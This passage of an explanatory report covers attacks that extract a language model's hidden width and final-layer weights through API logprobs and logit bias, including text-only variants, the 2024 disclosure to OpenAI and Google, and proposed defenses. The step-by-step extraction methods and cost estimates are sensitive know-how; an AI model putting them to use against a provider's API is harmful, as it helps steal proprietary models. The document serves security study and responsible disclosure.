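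Deeper networks are harder to reconstruct because an attacker can't directly control the inputs of the later layers, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the places where the slope jumps are in many cases enough to reconstruct all the layers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used a similar idea in a practical attack that recovers the first layer, strips it off and repeats the process on the next. They compare this to breaking a cipher by choosing what it encrypts, except that nobody designs neural networks to resist such an attack. They copied a digit recognizer with 100,000 weights in less than an hour with about three million queries, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 0.00000003.

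Extraction isn't guaranteed to work even for small networks. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that return zero for all but a tiny part of the possible inputs, so an attacker might need an astronomical number of queries to find a nonzero output. Trained networks don't usually behave this way.

### Why language models were out of reach

Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why these exact methods did not work on production language models:

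1. Language models take tokens as input. The exact attacks change an input by a tiny amount to measure a slope, and there is no token slightly further along than "cat".
2. They use activation functions other than ReLU, so the sharp jumps in slope may not exist.
3. They contain parts the attacks couldn't handle, including attention, normalization and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.
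4. They are far larger. Even the smallest LLaMA model has 70,000 times as many weights as the digit recognizers.
5. Their APIs return numbers with limited precision, whereas the 2020 attack assumed 64-bit arithmetic and complete outputs.

Cryptographers have since extended the exact methods. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites work on other activation functions and on attention. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, when the attacker doesn't know their design. The second and third reasons on the list are therefore weaker than they were in 2024. An attack on a language model would still have to handle token inputs and billions of weights.

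### Many scores from few numbers

The exact attacks on ReLU networks start at the input and work towards the output. Carlini and colleagues started at the output and stopped after one layer. They had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on the APIs of commercial language models.

For now, suppose that an attacker can see the logits of all tokens for any prompt. In practice, the team had to reconstruct them from logprobs and the logit bias setting. If $g(p)$ is the hidden vector for a prompt $p$ and $W$ is the embedding projection layer, the logits are

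$$z = W\, g(p)$$

With a vocabulary of $l$ tokens and a width of $h$, the matrix $W$ has $l$ rows and far fewer columns, only $h$.

A toy model with three tokens and a width of two shows why this matters. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 5). Multiplying each by $W$ gives these logits:

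| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4) |
| C | (2, 5) | (2, 5, 7) |

The attacker sees only the last column. Each set of three logits is a point in three-dimensional space, and because the third logit is always the sum of the other two, all the points lie on one plane. The logits for C equal 2.6 times those for A minus 0.2 times those for B, so they add no new dimension. Any other prompt would also give logits on this plane. A plane has two dimensions, so the hidden vector must have two numbers, $h = 2$.

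The vector of 32,000 logits from a LLaMA model of width 4,096 always lies in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. After enough queries, each new logit vector is a linear combination of earlier ones.

Carlini and colleagues state this as a lemma. Let $Q$ be the matrix whose columns are the logits for $n$ different prompts. Its rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. Then

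$$\text{rank}(Q) \leq h$$

and the two are equal if both $W$ and the matrix $H$ of hidden vectors have rank $h$.

Each column of $Q$ is $W$ times a hidden vector, so $Q = WH$. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and $W$ has only $h$ columns, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $h$. If $W$ has rank $h$, it maps different hidden vectors to different logits, so $Q$ has the same rank as $H$, which is $h$.

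The condition on $H$ means that the prompts must produce hidden vectors that together span all $h$ dimensions. This takes at least $h$ prompts, and random ones almost always work. Logits for any set of somewhat more than $h$ tokens are normally enough, so for the LLaMA model the attacker needs little more than an eighth of the vocabulary.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness, which they call the softmax bottleneck. They also used it to obtain scores for the full vocabulary with fewer queries. In the toy model, for example, someone who knows the plane can read two logits and add them to get the third. The researchers could also identify which model had produced a complete set of scores.

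The width is useful to a rival company because it often correlates with the total number of weights. Outsiders had previously tried to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models of known size.

### Finding the width in noisy numbers

Production models round the numbers they compute with, and may use only 16 or 8 bits for each. Rounding moves every answer slightly off the subspace, so no column of $Q$ is an exact combination of the others, and a strict calculation overestimates the rank. The researchers therefore needed a way to tell real dimensions from rounding errors.

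They used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that splits any matrix into three:

$$Q = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, as are those of $V$. $\Sigma$ contains only a list of numbers, called singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. If we treat the answers as points in space, each singular value measures how far the points spread from the origin along one direction of $U$. A singular value of zero means the points don't extend in that direction.

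The decomposition of the toy model's nine logits has three singular values. The table also shows what happens if rounding changes the last logit from 7 to 7.01:

| | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact logits | 10.62 | 2.28 | 0 |
| With 7.01 instead of 7 | 10.63 | 2.28 | 0.002 |

With the error, the matrix has rank three. But the first singular value is about five times the second, while the second is about 1,100 times the third. The attack divides each singular value by the next and places the boundary at the largest ratio, so it still finds a width of two.

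Carlini and colleagues demonstrate this on the version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights, which has a width of 2,048. Each answer adds a new dimension until they have sent 2,048 prompts, after which the number of large singular values stops growing and a sharp drop appears. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 did not meaningfully change the result.

The method also tolerates much larger errors. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy model of width 64 and added random noise to its logits. With noise about a ten-thousandth the size of the logits, the ratio at the boundary was about 25,000. With noise as large as the logits, the ratio fell to 2.6, but the boundary was still at 64.

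The singular values can also reveal how the model normalizes the hidden vector just before the last layer. Most language models do this with either RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm only rescales the vector, while LayerNorm first shifts its entries so that they average zero, which removes one dimension. Models with LayerNorm usually then add a fixed vector, which hides the missing dimension, but an attacker can cancel the fixed vector by subtracting the average answer from every answer. The number of large singular values then falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm, but not if it uses RMSNorm. This test correctly distinguished the two methods in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA.

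### From the width to the weights

The same decomposition contains most of the information in $W$. If the attacker keeps only the $h$ large singular values and the directions that go with them, the product $U\Sigma$ is a matrix of the same shape as $W$. Carlini and colleagues prove in a second lemma that

$$U\Sigma = W G$$

for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. Since $Q = WH$, multiplying both sides by $V$ gives $QV = WHV$. The left side equals $U\Sigma$, because the columns of $V$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. On the right, $HV$ is an $h \times h$ matrix, which is the $G$ in the lemma.

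In the toy model, the attacker can take a shortcut and simply use the logits for prompts A and B as the two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left is the attacker's version of the last layer, and $G$ consists of the two secret hidden vectors. For a real model, SVD is more precise than this shortcut because it combines many more answers.

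The attacker can't remove $G$ by sending more queries. A model with the matrix on the left as its last layer and the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2.6, −0.2) would return exactly the same logits for A, B and C as the original. In general, if one model multiplies its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix $S$ and another does not, the first can compensate by using $WS^{-1}$ as its last layer:

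$$(W S^{-1})(S\, g(p)) = W g(p)$$

This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the ReLU example, where doubling the next layer's weights could offset halving a neuron's weights.

For a language model, the argument needs one more step, because the changed hidden vectors must come from a working model of the same design. The researchers show how to build one by changing the weights that lead into and out of every layer. Normalization limits the choice of $S$, because it gives the hidden vector a fixed length, which most matrices would change. Orthogonal matrices, which represent rotations and reflections, preserve that length. Every model the researchers considered has at least some orthogonal changes that leave all its outputs the same, so no attack can recover $W$ exactly from the logits alone.

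Normalization gives the attacker extra information. Vectors of a fixed length lie on a sphere, and multiplying a sphere by a matrix stretches it into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval. If the attacker works out the exact shape of the ellipsoid from the logits, they recover $W$ up to an unknown orthogonal matrix. This reveals the lengths of the rows of $W$ and the angles between them, and so which tokens have similar weights in the last layer.

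For a model of width 4,096 with 32,000 tokens, $W$ has about 131 million entries. An arbitrary $G$ leaves about 17 million numbers undetermined, and an orthogonal $G$ leaves about 8 million. But fitting the ellipsoid would take over 8 million complete sets of logits, and the computing time grows with up to the sixth power of the width. Carlini and colleagues got the method to work on a Pythia model with only 14 million weights and consider it impractical for large production models. Khilar did the same on the toy model of width 64, recovering $W$ almost perfectly apart from the unknown rotation. The error in $W$ grew in proportion to the noise, even though the width came out right every time.

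It may be possible to resolve the remaining ambiguity, because the proof assumes that weights can take any value. Companies often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only 16 or 256 values. Of the infinitely many matrices $WG$, there might be only one whose entries are all allowed values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known fast method works in every case, but Carlini and colleagues point out that particular cases could be easier.

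Carlini and colleagues note that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used a method very similar to theirs in 2021 to recover a secret last layer, but on models whose other layers were public. The 2024 attack needs no knowledge of the other layers. It also reveals almost nothing about them, because it depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication.

### Tests on six open models

Before attacking any product, Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six models with public weights, so they could check the results themselves. They calculated the $G$ that best matched the recovered matrix to the true one, then measured the typical difference between the two matrices' entries.

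| Model | True width | Width found | Typical error in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

For LLaMA 7B, a wrong matrix would fit badly even with the best $G$, because each column of $W$ gives 32,000 equations for only 4,096 unknowns. The typical difference between the true weights and those of a randomly initialized model was 0.02, which the researchers say is 100 to 500 times the error of their reconstruction. By their own figures, it is only 33 to 50 times the error for the two GPT-2 models, though the match is still close.

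Two of the estimated widths are one too low. In their web summary, the researchers attribute the Pythia 1.4B error to normalization. This seems inconsistent with their argument in the paper that the fixed vector added after LayerNorm normally restores the lost dimension. The stated uncertainty is also one, so the difference may not be meaningful.

The result for GPT-2 Small is too far off for that. To find out why, the researchers ran the model on 10,000 prompts and applied SVD to its hidden vectors, which an outside attacker could not see. At the model's default precision, these vectors varied in only 757 directions. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 64-bit numbers, they found all 768, but the last dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest. GPT-2 Small's hidden vectors have 768 dimensions, but the model behaves almost exactly like one with 757, so the attack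 had correctly measured the number of dimensions it uses. This is consistent with the lemma, which guarantees only that the rank is no greater than the width. Khilar reproduced the effect by confining a toy model's hidden vectors to fewer dimensions than its width, and the attack returned the smaller number.

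## 2024: the attack on OpenAI's models and the changes OpenAI and Google made

To find a model's width, Carlini and colleagues needed the logits of a few thousand tokens for each prompt, but they knew of no production API that returned logits. In late 2023, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. But it also accepted a logit bias, which the team used to work out the score of any token they chose.

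### Reading the score of any token

If an API returned the top five logits instead of logprobs, an attacker could push any five tokens into the top five by adding a large bias $B$ to each, then read their scores and subtract $B$. Repeating this across the vocabulary, five tokens at a time, would give every logit for that prompt.

With logprobs, the subtraction no longer works. If the attacker biases only token $i$, the API returns

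$$y_i = z_i + B - \log\Big(e^{z_i + B} + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the original logit. The last term depends on the bias and on the scores of the whole vocabulary, which the attacker doesn't know. It is the same for every token in one answer, however. The attacker therefore leaves the likeliest token, $R$, without a bias and uses it as a reference. Subtracting one logprob from the other cancels the unknown term:

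$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

(Carlini and colleagues print this equation with $-B$, which contradicts their own definitions. The equivalent formula in Finlayson and colleagues has the right sign.)

In the earlier example about a television show, the likeliest next token was "My", with a logprob of −0.479. Suppose the attacker wants the scores of "green", "Paris", "cat" and "seven", which are all far too unlikely to appear in the top five, and adds 20 to each. With invented scores for the four words, the API would return these logprobs:

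| Token | Bias | Logprob returned | Calculation | Logit below that of "My" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 20 | −0.243 | −11.243 + 0.243 + 20 | 9.0 |
| Paris | 20 | −1.743 | −11.243 + 1.743 + 20 | 10.5 |
| cat | 20 | −3.243 | −11.243 + 3.243 + 20 | 12.0 |
| seven | 20 | −6.243 | −11.243 + 6.243 + 20 | 15.0 |
| My | 0 | −11.243 | reference | 0 |

The bias lowered the logprob of "My" from −0.479 to −11.243, but this doesn't matter because all five tokens share the same denominator. The attacker never learns the logit of "My" and sets it to zero.

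The reference token takes one of the five places, so each query yields four new scores. Getting the scores for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

Carlini and colleagues also worked out how to get five scores per query without a reference token. Adding the same amount to all logits changes nothing, so the attacker can choose the amount that makes their exponentials add up to one. Each biased token's logit then follows from the five logprobs alone:

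$$z_i = y_i - B - \log\Big(1 - (1 - e^{-B})\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{y_j}\Big)$$

In practice this method is worse than using a reference token. A large bias gives the promoted tokens nearly all the probability (99.998% in the example above), so the expression in brackets is a tiny difference between two almost equal numbers, and rounding errors make it very inaccurate. The attacker can ask again with a different bias, but then the method no longer saves queries. In tests it needed 0.64 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the reference token, and recovered only half as many correct bits.

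A better way to save money is to have the model write a longer answer. The attacker gives one token, say "x", a bias so large that the model writes nothing else. Four other tokens get a slightly smaller bias, which lifts them into the top five but never high enough to be chosen. The API returns the top five logprobs at every position in the answer. Each position is in effect a new prompt, one "x" longer than the last, so an answer of ten tokens gives four scores for each of ten prompts.

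This matters most for chat models, because OpenAI's API added about seven tokens of template to every gpt-3.5-turbo query. A query with one token of prompt and one of output used nine tokens and returned four scores. With ten tokens of output, it used 18 tokens and returned 40 scores, which is a fifth as many tokens per score.

### How many queries a width of 2,048 takes

The width is the number of independent directions in the answers. To find a width of 2,048, an attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 prompts and, for each, the scores of slightly more than 2,048 tokens. That is about 4.2 million scores, which takes just over a million queries at four scores per query.

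Carlini and colleagues report "under 4 million" queries for babbage, an OpenAI model of this width. They give only upper limits and don't break them down, so the fourfold gap between the estimate and their limit may come only from generous rounding and some spare prompts. For ada, whose width is 1,024, the same estimate gives about 260,000 queries, and the reported limit is 2 million.

The estimates are closer to the reported limits for the full layer, which requires the scores of every token. These older models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so extracting the layer would take around 26 million queries for babbage and 13 million for ada, compared with reported limits of 40 million and 20 million. The cost is low because each query is only a few tokens long.

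### The results for five models

The team attacked five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024. It chose them because they were the only production models it could get permission to attack in advance.

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the full layer | Typical error in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
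| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not extracted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues published the first three. They saw no harm in this because OpenAI had never confirmed those widths before and had since deprecated the models. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models.

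The team recovered about 100 million of babbage's weights for $12, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix that no attack of this kind can determine. The errors for ada and babbage were about the same as for the two GPT-2 models the team tested earlier. Measuring these errors requires the true weights, so the team must have relied on OpenAI for this check.

The team later used the data they had collected on ada and babbage to test which type of normalization the models used. The number of large singular values fell by one for both models, which indicates LayerNorm. They couldn't run the test on the gpt-3.5 models because they had already deleted the data from those models for security reasons.

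Some descriptions of this work, including parts of the paper, overstate what the team achieved. According to the notes to their results, Carlini and colleagues never extracted the last layer of babbage-002 or of either gpt-3.5 model, to keep the weights secure, though they write elsewhere in the paper that both attacks worked on all five models. Their costs for those three layers are estimates based on the models' sizes. For ChatGPT, they obtained only the width, a single number. They report no measurement for Google's PaLM-2, although its API had the same weakness and nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind. Yet they write in their web summary that it was possible to steal part of ChatGPT or of PaLM-2.

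The full attack would very likely have worked on gpt-3.5-turbo. The mathematics is the same, the recovered width was exactly right, and extracting the whole layer only requires repeating the queries for the rest of the vocabulary. Success against PaLM-2 is less certain, because small differences between APIs can matter a great deal.

OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted anything and later confirmed the results. The team then deleted all the data. Eric Wallace, a co-author, worked at OpenAI and had contributed to the earlier attacks on GPT-2 and on commercial translation services. OpenAI's cooperation makes the widths more certain than the 2023 estimates of ChatGPT's memorized text, but it also means that outsiders have to take the two most interesting numbers on trust.

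Carlini and colleagues saw no practical consequences of knowing the last layer, which is only a small part of a model. They were worried that anyone could recover exact weights from a deployed language model at all.

### The same discovery in California

Finlayson and two colleagues at the University of Southern California found the weakness independently and also published in March 2024. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI did not confirm their number. They don't mention asking OpenAI for permission.

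They queried version 0125 of the model between 1 and 19 February 2024. Like Carlini and colleagues, they recovered scores with a logit bias and a reference token, but they found that OpenAI's API sometimes returned slightly different scores for the same prompt. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. Mixing scores from different copies would corrupt the data, so they left two tokens without a bias instead of one. Biasing the other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two tokens' logprobs, but the gap differs slightly from copy to copy, so they could use it to identify which copy produced an answer.

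This precaution requires many more queries, because each query returns only three new scores and the attacker has to keep querying until one copy has supplied the full set. With four copies, reading the scores of 100,000 tokens for one prompt takes about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000. Finding only the width costs much less because it doesn't require scores for the whole vocabulary, and the researchers put the cost for gpt-3.5-turbo at under $1,000.

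The researchers first tested the method on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at each model's width. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they collected almost 6,000 sets of scores, and the drop came between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values.

However, the published estimate is 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that designers traditionally set the width to a power of two, and that errors in the data can only make it look larger. If 504 of their sets of scores were corrupted, a model of width 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600. Most known models of width 4,096 have about 7 billion weights, so they inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. Its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights at a time.

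The measurement is good evidence that the width was at most about 4,650, but much weaker evidence that it was exactly 4,096. Many language models have widths that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536), GPT-2 XL (1,600) and two of the LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement without any corrupted data. The guess of 7 billion weights depends on the width being 4,096, so it is at least as uncertain.

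### A fingerprint for models

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in a model's image, their term for the subspace that contains all of its outputs, than in the model's width. The image depends on the last layer, so two different models will almost never share one, and it can be used to identify a model.

They demonstrated this with versions of a 70-million-weight Pythia model saved at different points in its training. A set of scores from the version saved at step 120,000 fitted only that version's subspace, not those of the versions saved just before and after it or of the other models they tried. Identifying a model this way does not require knowing the prompt.

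Customers could use the fingerprint to check whether a company had changed a model without telling them. Software that works well with one version may fail with the next, and a customer who sees worse answers can't easily tell a changed model from bad luck. Different changes would leave different traces:

| Change in the model's answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Same scores, same subspace | No update |
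| New scores, same subspace | A new hidden instruction, or further training that left the last layer alone |
| New scores, subspace changed in a few dimensions | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights |
| New scores, new subspace | Full fine-tuning |

The fingerprint could also expose a company that sold access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, even if a hidden instruction disguised the model's style. A match is strong evidence of copying, but a missing match doesn't rule it out, because the company could fine-tune the model slightly to avoid detection.

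An attacker or auditor who knows the subspace also needs fewer queries to get further sets of scores. For a model of width 4,096, the scores of about 4,096 tokens determine all the others, so a full set takes about 800 queries instead of 25,000. If the first team to find the subspace published it, others could reuse it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest several more uses, such as finding tokens that a model can never rank first, but they did not test these.

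They conclude that companies should treat the leak as a feature and leave their APIs as they are. They argue that knowing the width doesn't help a rival build a better model, and that it was already possible to imitate a model from its answers. They also argue that the leak would give customers a way to check what they are paying for.

The argument about harm is convincing for the width, and Carlini and colleagues agree that knowing the last layer has no immediate use. The benefits are less certain. Nobody showed that the method could detect a real change in a production model, and the LoRA test still lacked an efficient algorithm. Customers can address the most common worry more cheaply by sending the same prompts every week and comparing the ordinary logprobs, which will reveal most updates. The subspace adds information on the kind of change, and evidence that doesn't depend on the company's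 word.

Such evidence would be more useful now than in 2024. OpenAI's API has offered a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company alters the set-up behind a model, but OpenAI's current reference page marks it as deprecated.

### Two decisions about publishing a width

Carlini and colleagues measured the exact width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and confirmed it with OpenAI, but have kept it secret. Finlayson and colleagues published an uncertain estimate of the width of another version, which nobody has confirmed.

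Both decisions are defensible. Carlini and colleagues depended on OpenAI's permission, and without its cooperation they could have measured the widths but not verified them. Withholding two numbers was a small concession in return. Finlayson and colleagues had made no such agreement, and they argued that customers should be able to find out these details for themselves. An outsider who wanted to check the widths would have had to repeat the attack, but OpenAI had changed its API by the time the papers came out.

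### From the first notice to the fix

The team had a working attack in November 2023, three years after having the idea, and in December notified every company they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several others whose APIs might have related weaknesses. After the usual 90 days Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper appeared on 11 March.

Parts of the method became public before then. In November 2023 John Morris and colleagues published a way to recover a model's full scores with logit bias, and two more groups described similar procedures during the 90 days. None of the three groups used the scores to find the model's width. Their work still supports the team's view that secrecy would not have protected companies for long, and Finlayson and colleagues' independent discovery supports it more strongly.

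According to Carlini and colleagues, both companies restricted the combined use of logit bias and logprobs. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting logprobs for the tokens of their own prompt. The team gives no further detail on Google's change. OpenAI's customers worked out what had changed on the company's developer forum, where a user reported in *Logit_bias does not work now* that since 3 March a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs.

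This stops the reference-token attack completely. An attacker can still force the model to write "cat", but the top of the list remains "My", "one" and "the", with their original scores.

The change also broke some legitimate software. Developers commonly used the two settings for multiple choice, such as sorting a customer's message into category A, B, C, D or E. Adding 100 to those five letters guaranteed that the API would return only those tokens, with their relative probabilities. After the change, the list showed what the model would have written without the added 100, which could be words such as "The" or "Option". The user who reported the change had relied on this method and asked for a workaround.

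OpenAI made up for part of the loss. By 4 March, according to *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the API returned up to twenty logprobs instead of five. If all the letters are among the twenty, a developer can calculate each letter's share of their combined probability. For example, if A has a probability of 30%, B has 10% and the other letters have almost none, A's share is 75%. If a letter isn't among the twenty, its score is no longer available.

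Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so it had nothing to fix. Carlini and colleagues say this shows that one small choice in API design can have large effects.

### Attacking without logprobs

The change made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. As long as customers can set a logit bias and a temperature of zero, which makes the model always write its top-scoring token, they can work out the scores from the text alone.

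In the earlier example, "cat" scored 12 below "My". An attacker who doesn't know this adds 50 to "cat", and the model writes "cat", so the gap is less than 50. They try 25 and then 12.5, and the model writes "cat" both times. At 6.25 the model writes "My" again, so the gap is between 6.25 and 12.5. Each query halves the range, and after ten queries the attacker knows the gap is between 11.91 and 12.01.

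Searching for one token at a time is slow, so a faster version biases up to 300 tokens at once. If the model outputs "cat", the biased score of "cat" must be higher than all the others, so a single answer gives hundreds of inequalities. A program combines the inequalities from many answers to narrow the possible range of every score. This works best if the attacker sets the biases so that each token is roughly equally likely to be the output, because a predictable result reveals little.

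Carlini and colleagues compared six methods by how many queries they needed for each score and how many bits of it they got right:

| Method | What the API reveals | Correct bits | Queries per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five scores at once | Top five logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 only | Top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Halving, one token at a time | Text only | 7.2 | 10.0 |
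| Many tokens at once | Text only | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, equal chances | Text only | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The best text-only method needs about 15 times as many queries as the reference-token method, though elsewhere the researchers estimate that it costs ten times as much. At those rates, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost $2,000 to $3,000 instead of $200, and extracting its full layer perhaps $20,000 to $30,000. Those prices would deter a student but not a rival company. The number of queries might be a bigger obstacle than the price, since several hundred million short queries with unusual biases are hard to overlook.

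The researchers calculated that no text-only method could need much less than three queries per score for similar precision, so theirs is close to the best possible. The limit arises because a query that biases 300 tokens has about 300 possible outcomes and so reveals at most about eight bits of information. The calculation also assumes that a token's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Real scores cluster, so a method that exploits this might do somewhat better.

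The lower precision is not much of an obstacle, at least for the width, which Khilar could find even in very noisy scores.

Finlayson and colleagues estimate that finding the subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $16,000 from text alone, compared with about $500 using logprobs. The $16,000 estimate is too low for the halving method, because it assumes eight queries per token, and narrowing a range of 100 to a millionth takes 27. They also argue that OpenAI's fix is insufficient because their shortcut lowers the cost of later queries to a practical level. This is true for someone who already knows the subspace, but an attacker who wants the width or the layer must first pay the full cost of finding it.

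The "bias of −1" method in the table was a test of how much companies could restrict the settings and still leak scores. Suppose that the API shows only the top token's logprob and that the only bias it accepts is −1. If an attacker lowers token $t$ by one, the top token becomes slightly more likely, and the size of the change reveals the probability of $t$:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\,y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}} - 1}{e^{-1} - 1}$$

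Here $y_{\text{top}}$ and $y'_{\text{top}}$ are the top token's logprobs before and after the bias is applied. In the television example, a bias of −1 on "one" raises the probability of "My" from 61.94% to 69.77%, and the formula returns 17.75%, the correct probability of "one". For very rare tokens, the change is so small that rounding hides it, which explains the method's poor precision. OpenAI's fix blocks this method too, because the bias no longer changes the logprobs.

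### Other ways to stop it

Both teams considered alternatives, and the most effective ones remove features that customers use. Removing logit bias altogether would stop every attack described here, but developers need it for ordinary tasks. On its help page, OpenAI gives the example of a recipe site that bans the word "pot" for cooks who don't own one, or makes "microwave" more likely. Researchers also use logit bias to restrict a model's output to a fixed format.

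A block-list would let customers ban tokens but not promote them, which would preserve the most popular of these functions. Carlini and colleagues say that this would prevent their attack, but that seems right only if the list is short or the ban doesn't affect the logprobs. If the list were unlimited and the logprobs were calculated after the ban, an attacker could leave the top token in place, ban the next four, read the logprobs of the four that replace them and continue down the vocabulary.

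A company could instead limit the number of biased queries for each prompt, since the attacker needs at least as many scores per prompt as the model's width. The limit must not depend on the true width, or it would reveal it. Because an attacker can open many accounts, the company would have to keep a shared record of all customers' prompts, which is itself a privacy risk. Programs that look for suspicious query patterns avoid a fixed limit, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

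Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful to everyone. Though it makes the recovered weights less accurate, the model's width is still easy to find.

The remaining proposals change the model. The leak exists because the last layer turns a short vector into a long list of scores by multiplying it by a matrix. A developer could add another layer with a nonlinear step in between, but the final matrix would then need at least as many columns as there are tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that matrix would have at least 10 billion weights, more than all of LLaMA 7B. Finlayson and colleagues point to models that read and write single bytes instead of tokens, though the company would have to train a new model. A byte has only 256 possible values, fewer than the width of any large model, so the scores would no longer lie in a smaller subspace.

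The most unusual defense is to fake the model's width. The company adds extra columns to the last layer of a finished model and feeds them random noise, weak enough not to affect the answers but strong enough to make the columns look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024. The change costs the company little, and customers would not notice it. An attacker might be able to average out the noise by repeating each prompt, unless the company made the noise identical every time. The false width would also mislead an honest auditor.

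Given these choices, separating the two settings was sensible because OpenAI and Google could do it quickly, without retraining their models, and most customers kept both settings.

### What the APIs allow now

As of November 2026, OpenAI still lists both settings on its chat API reference page. Support varies between models, and the page has no warning that the bias does not affect the logprobs. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a forum user explained this to another customer, and why it happens.

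The question mostly doesn't arise for newer models, because they limit or withhold logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 returns logprobs and accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, which is the default, and the original GPT-5 models always reject both. Even with reasoning off, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report getting errors when they request logprobs from GPT-5.2, and an empty list instead of the top tokens from the later GPT-5.4 series. GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning, so it returns no logprobs.

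In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service listed logprobs, temperature and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models. Without logit bias, even the text-only attack doesn't work. OpenAI doesn't present these restrictions as a security measure, and they may have other reasons. For example, a reasoning model writes a long hidden text before its answer, and a bias could disrupt that text.

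Google's position is less clear. Its own interface for Gemini offers logprobs. Google also runs an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so that developers can switch without rewriting their software. A user reports in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that a request to this interface for logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an error. Logprobs alone reveal the scores of only the most likely tokens, which change with every prompt. The 2024 attack needs the scores of the same few thousand tokens each time, so it would work on Gemini only if customers could also choose which tokens' scores to see.

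## Since 2024: how much more of a model can be copied through queries

The 2024 attack recovered the last layers of two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage. OpenAI did not publish babbage's total size, so outsiders can only estimate what share of its weights the attack recovered. Pythia 1.4B, an open model of the same width and nearly the same vocabulary, is a reasonable stand-in. Its last layer has about 103 million of its 1.4 billion weights, or 7%. The share is smaller in larger models, about 2% for LLaMA 7B and 0.4% for LLaMA 65B.

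These weights can't produce text on their own, because computing the hidden vector takes all the other layers, which the attacker doesn't have.

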